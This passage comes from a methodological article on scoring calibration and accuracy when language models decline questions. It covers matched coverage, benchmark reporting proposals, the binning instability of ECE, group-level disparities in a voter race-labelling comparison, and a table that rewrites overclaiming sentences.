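| The 9,088 voters both tools labelled | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Matched coverage: pyethnicity's most confident 50.5% | 89.3% | 94.1% |

Haiku's lead of 10.8 points disappears under either method. The same thing happened when the researchers asked for the usual gender of Chinese names. Haiku matched the majority gender on 85.1% of the names it labelled, while Genderize.io, a database lookup service, matched it on 70.4% of the names it labelled. On the 735 names that both labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4% of the time.

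Comparing models only on questions they all answered means no model gains from an easier mix. But which questions count then depends largely on the most cautious model. Pyethnicity was 66.6% accurate on the voters Haiku left unlabelled, so the comparison dropped the harder half of the test and didn't count the labels pyethnicity got right there. The common set also shrinks as models are added. If five models each answered a random 60% of the questions, all five would have answered only about 8%. Real models tend to decline the same hard questions, which leaves a larger but easier common set.

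To match coverage, the evaluator drops the least confident answers of the model that answers more, until both models answer the same share of questions. Each model is then scored on its own set of questions. For example, Pyethnicity's most confident half contained 29.4% of the Black voters in the sample, while Haiku's labelled half contained 25.0%. The method also requires a confidence for every answer, and it fails when many answers have the same confidence, as model A's do. Because the cutoff replaces the model's own decisions about which questions to answer, the comparison may describe a system that nobody uses.

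### Ravikumar's argument for matched coverage

Ravikumar argues that readers can't compare calibration figures across models without knowing each model's coverage, and that the figures are strictly comparable only when the models have the same coverage. He points out that a model that answers only where it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

WRU, software that estimates race from census counts of surnames, gives a probability for each label. In Pipal and colleagues' data, dropping the labels with low probabilities lowers the ECE, even though WRU's probabilities don't change. The ECE calculated from their published bins is 11.3 points over all 17,998 voters. Keeping only labels with a probability above 80% reduces coverage to 46% and the ECE to 3.4 points. Above 90%, coverage is 31% and the ECE is 0.9 points.

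The effect can also go the other way, as it did for GPT-5 mini in *I-CALM*. Ravikumar's requirement still applies because a change in coverage can distort the comparison in either direction.

He makes four proposals for benchmarks:

1. Score three outcomes (right, wrong and declined) instead of two, and publish the results over a range of confidence thresholds. As long as a wrong answer never earns more than declining, any set of payoffs ranks models in the same way as some single threshold, so the range covers every case.
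2. Report the abstention rate beside accuracy, broken down by type of problem. An accuracy of 85% means something different with 5% of questions declined than with 40%.
3. Separate the questions on which declining is the correct response. Some are easy to identify, such as a request for the current time in a particular village when the model has no clock. Others depend on whether the model happens to know a fact, and Ravikumar considers these an open problem. He suggests grouping questions by difficulty or subject in the meantime.
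4. Report ECE and the Brier score beside accuracy, and say exactly how the ECE was calculated.

The points from the first proposal compare what each model did, so they don't require matched coverage. Ravikumar doesn't claim that the four proposals are sufficient. None of them includes forced answers, and without those, two quite different models can look almost the same.

### Two models with the same coverage

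Suppose model B gives the same answers as model A and declines the same 36 hard questions, differing only in its stated confidence. Model A states 90% on every question. Model B states 95% on the 60 easy questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 35% on the 40 hard ones, of which it would get 10 right if it answered them all.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 58, 6, 36 | 58, 6, 36 |
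| Error capture | 82% | 82% |
| Correct-answer retention | 87% | 87% |
| ECE, 64 answered | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Brier score, 64 answered | 0.085 | 0.057 |
| Discrimination (AUROC), 64 answered | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| ECE, all 100 | 23 points | 4 points |
| Brier score, all 100 | 0.274 | 0.108 |
| Discrimination (AUROC), all 100 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The models have the same coverage and answer the same questions, so this comparison meets the requirements of both methods. Yet their ECEs are identical on the answered questions and 19 points apart on the full set. The Brier score and AUROC on the answered questions give some hint of a difference, but a reader couldn't tell from either that model A would be overconfident by 23 points if it had to answer every question.

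Both models can distinguish most of the hard questions from the easy ones. This ability affects whether each model answers, but only in model B does it also affect the stated confidence. If a developer switches off declining, model A will still state 90% on the hard questions, and model B will state 35%. A program could then screen out model B's answers to the hard questions by withholding those with stated confidence below 70%, but no cutoff would work for model A.

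### Breakdowns by difficulty, subject and group

A single average can hide large calibration errors. Model A answers 60 easy questions, on which it is underconfident by 5 points, and 4 hard ones, on which it is overconfident by 65, so the errors almost cancel. If the evaluator scores easy and hard questions in separate bins, model A's ECE on the same 64 answers rises from 0.6 points to almost 9, while model B's stays at 0.6.

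This breakdown can reveal a problem without any forced answers, provided the model answers at least some hard questions. The evaluator should define difficulty without using the model's own replies, for example by the share of other models that get a question right or by the popularity of its subject, which *I-CALM* used. If "hard" means "often declined", the breakdown will show little overconfidence on hard questions simply because there are few answers to examine.

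A breakdown by subject shows which questions a calibration score mainly covers. If a model answers most history questions and declines most chemistry questions, its score mainly reflects its history answers, and a chemist should not rely on it.

Declining can also fall unevenly on groups of people, as it did in Haiku's labels for the North Carolina voters.

| Self-reported group | Share Haiku labelled | Right, among those labelled | Right, among all |
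|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% |

Haiku's overall accuracy of 89.3% therefore comes mostly from Hispanic and Asian voters, and it is much too high for Black voters.

A lower answer rate for one group is not necessarily unfair. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that rightly declines medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the knowledge to answer them. A model does harm when it declines more often for one group on equally difficult questions. To distinguish the two cases, he recommends reporting accuracy on attempted questions for each language or group, matched for difficulty, alongside the abstention rate.

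Pipal and colleagues' results allow a rough version of that check, using pyethnicity's accuracy to measure difficulty. Among Hispanic voters, pyethnicity was right on 94.1% of those Haiku labelled and 43.1% of those it did not, so Haiku mostly skipped difficult names. Among White voters the figures were 91.8% and 85.7%, which suggests that Haiku skipped many names it could have labelled. But pyethnicity leans toward the label "White", which it gave to 34% of Black voters, so it may be right about many White voters whose names are not easy.

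Image and text classifiers showed a similar pattern before language models were widely used. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found cases where declining more often raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy for the worst-off group. Even where every group improved, the groups that were already most accurate gained the most. Declining did help every group when models were trained to be about equally accurate across groups when answering everything. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the disparities to uncertainty concentrated in groups that are under-represented in the data.

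Breaking results down by group does not reveal selection within a group. Haiku's labels put the average age difference between White and Black voters at 10.3 years, when the true figure was 4.3. About 4.4 of the 6 extra years came from excluding the voters Haiku left unlabelled. Weighting the groups differently would not correct this, because within each group the labelled voters differed in age from the unlabelled ones.

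### Few answers and unstable scores

Declined questions leave fewer answers to score, and each breakdown divides those answers into smaller groups. In an extreme example from Terven and colleagues, the filter on the original model's rescaled confidence at the 85% threshold released two of 2,000 answers on TriviaQA, both right, and one of 500 on NQ-Open, which was wrong. The selective risks were 0% and 100%, with 95% intervals of 0% to 84% and 3% to 100%, respectively.

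Chance also pushes ECE upward. On a limited number of answers, even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy will rarely match its stated confidence exactly, and ECE counts a mismatch in either direction as error. Suppose such a model spreads its answers evenly over five confidence levels, from 55% to 95%. Its expected ECE is about 2 points if it answers 1,000 questions and about 7 if it answers 100. A model that declined 900 of the 1,000 questions would therefore look about 5 points worse than an equally calibrated model that answered them all.

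More bins make this worse because each bin has fewer answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) studies a version of ECE that squares the differences, and finds that its statistical bias is negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of answers. It cites a proposal to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of answers, so that eight times as many answers would justify only twice as many bins.

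An evaluator can interpret an ECE by comparing it with the average ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same stated confidences. For 64 answers at 90%, that average is about 3 points. Model A's 0.6 points is lower than a perfectly calibrated model would usually get, and a rival with 3 points would not be demonstrably worse. On the full set, model B's ECE of 4 points is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, while model A's 23 points is far higher.

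Positive and negative errors can cancel in the calibration gap, so it doesn't have this upward bias and its interval is easier to interpret. For model A's 64 answers, the gap is −0.6 points with a 95% interval from about −6 to +9, so these answers are consistent with slight underconfidence or considerable overconfidence. For all 100 questions, the gap is +23 points with an interval from about +15 to +33.

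The ECE also depends on the bin boundaries, because language models state so few different numbers. Suppose a model states confidences of 85%, 90% and 95% on 100 answers each and gets 90, 80 and 97 right. If the answers at 90% share a bin with those at 85%, the ECE is 2.3 points. If they share one with those at 95%, it is 4.3 points, and if each number has its own bin, it is 5.7. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found this kind of instability in GPT-5.2 on MMLU, where the model mostly stated values such as 90%, 95% and 100%. Changing from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

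When a model states its confidence as a number, the simplest choice is one bin per number, if each number has enough answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses an automatic method called ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The evaluator should use the same binning method for every model and report it.

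Each group needs a minimum number of questions. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds only for groups with at least 30 calibration questions. Model A's four answers to hard questions are consistent with an accuracy anywhere from 1% to 81% on such questions. Including its forced answers adds 36 hard questions and narrows that range considerably.

Comparisons between two models are more precise if both answer the same questions and the evaluator scores both on the same resampled sets of those questions. Terven and colleagues resampled this way 10,000 times. On TriviaQA, their trained judge scored 0.018 points per question more than the simpler filter, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. They chose 99% because they had planned five comparisons, and 95% intervals would have made at least one false finding too likely.

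### Sentences that claim too much

A calibration claim should name the questions it covers. The sentences on the left leave that out or go beyond the evidence, and those on the right state what the figures support.

| Overclaim | Corrected version |
|---|---|
| "Model A is well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.6 points." | "On the 64 of 100 questions it answered, model A stated 90% and was right 90.6% of the time. With forced answers for the other 36, it was overconfident by 23 points." |
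| "Models A and B are equally well calibrated." | "Models A and B both have an ECE of 0.6 points on the same 64 answered questions. On all 100 questions, the ECE is 23 points for A and 4 for B." |
| "Letting model A decline improved its confidence estimates." | "When model A could decline, its coverage fell from 100% to 64% and its ECE on answered questions from 23 points to 0.6. Its stated confidence did not change." |
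| "Model A knows what it doesn't know." | "Judging by its forced answers, model A declined 27 of the 33 questions it would have got wrong and 9 of the 67 it would have got right. It stated 90% confidence in all of them." |
| "Haiku is more accurate than pyethnicity." | "Haiku was right on 89.3% of the voters it labelled, who made up half the sample. Pyethnicity was right on 90.0% of the same voters and 78.5% of all voters." |
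| "The filter makes no errors at a threshold of 85%." | "At a threshold of 85%, the filter released 2 of 2,000 answers, and both were right." |
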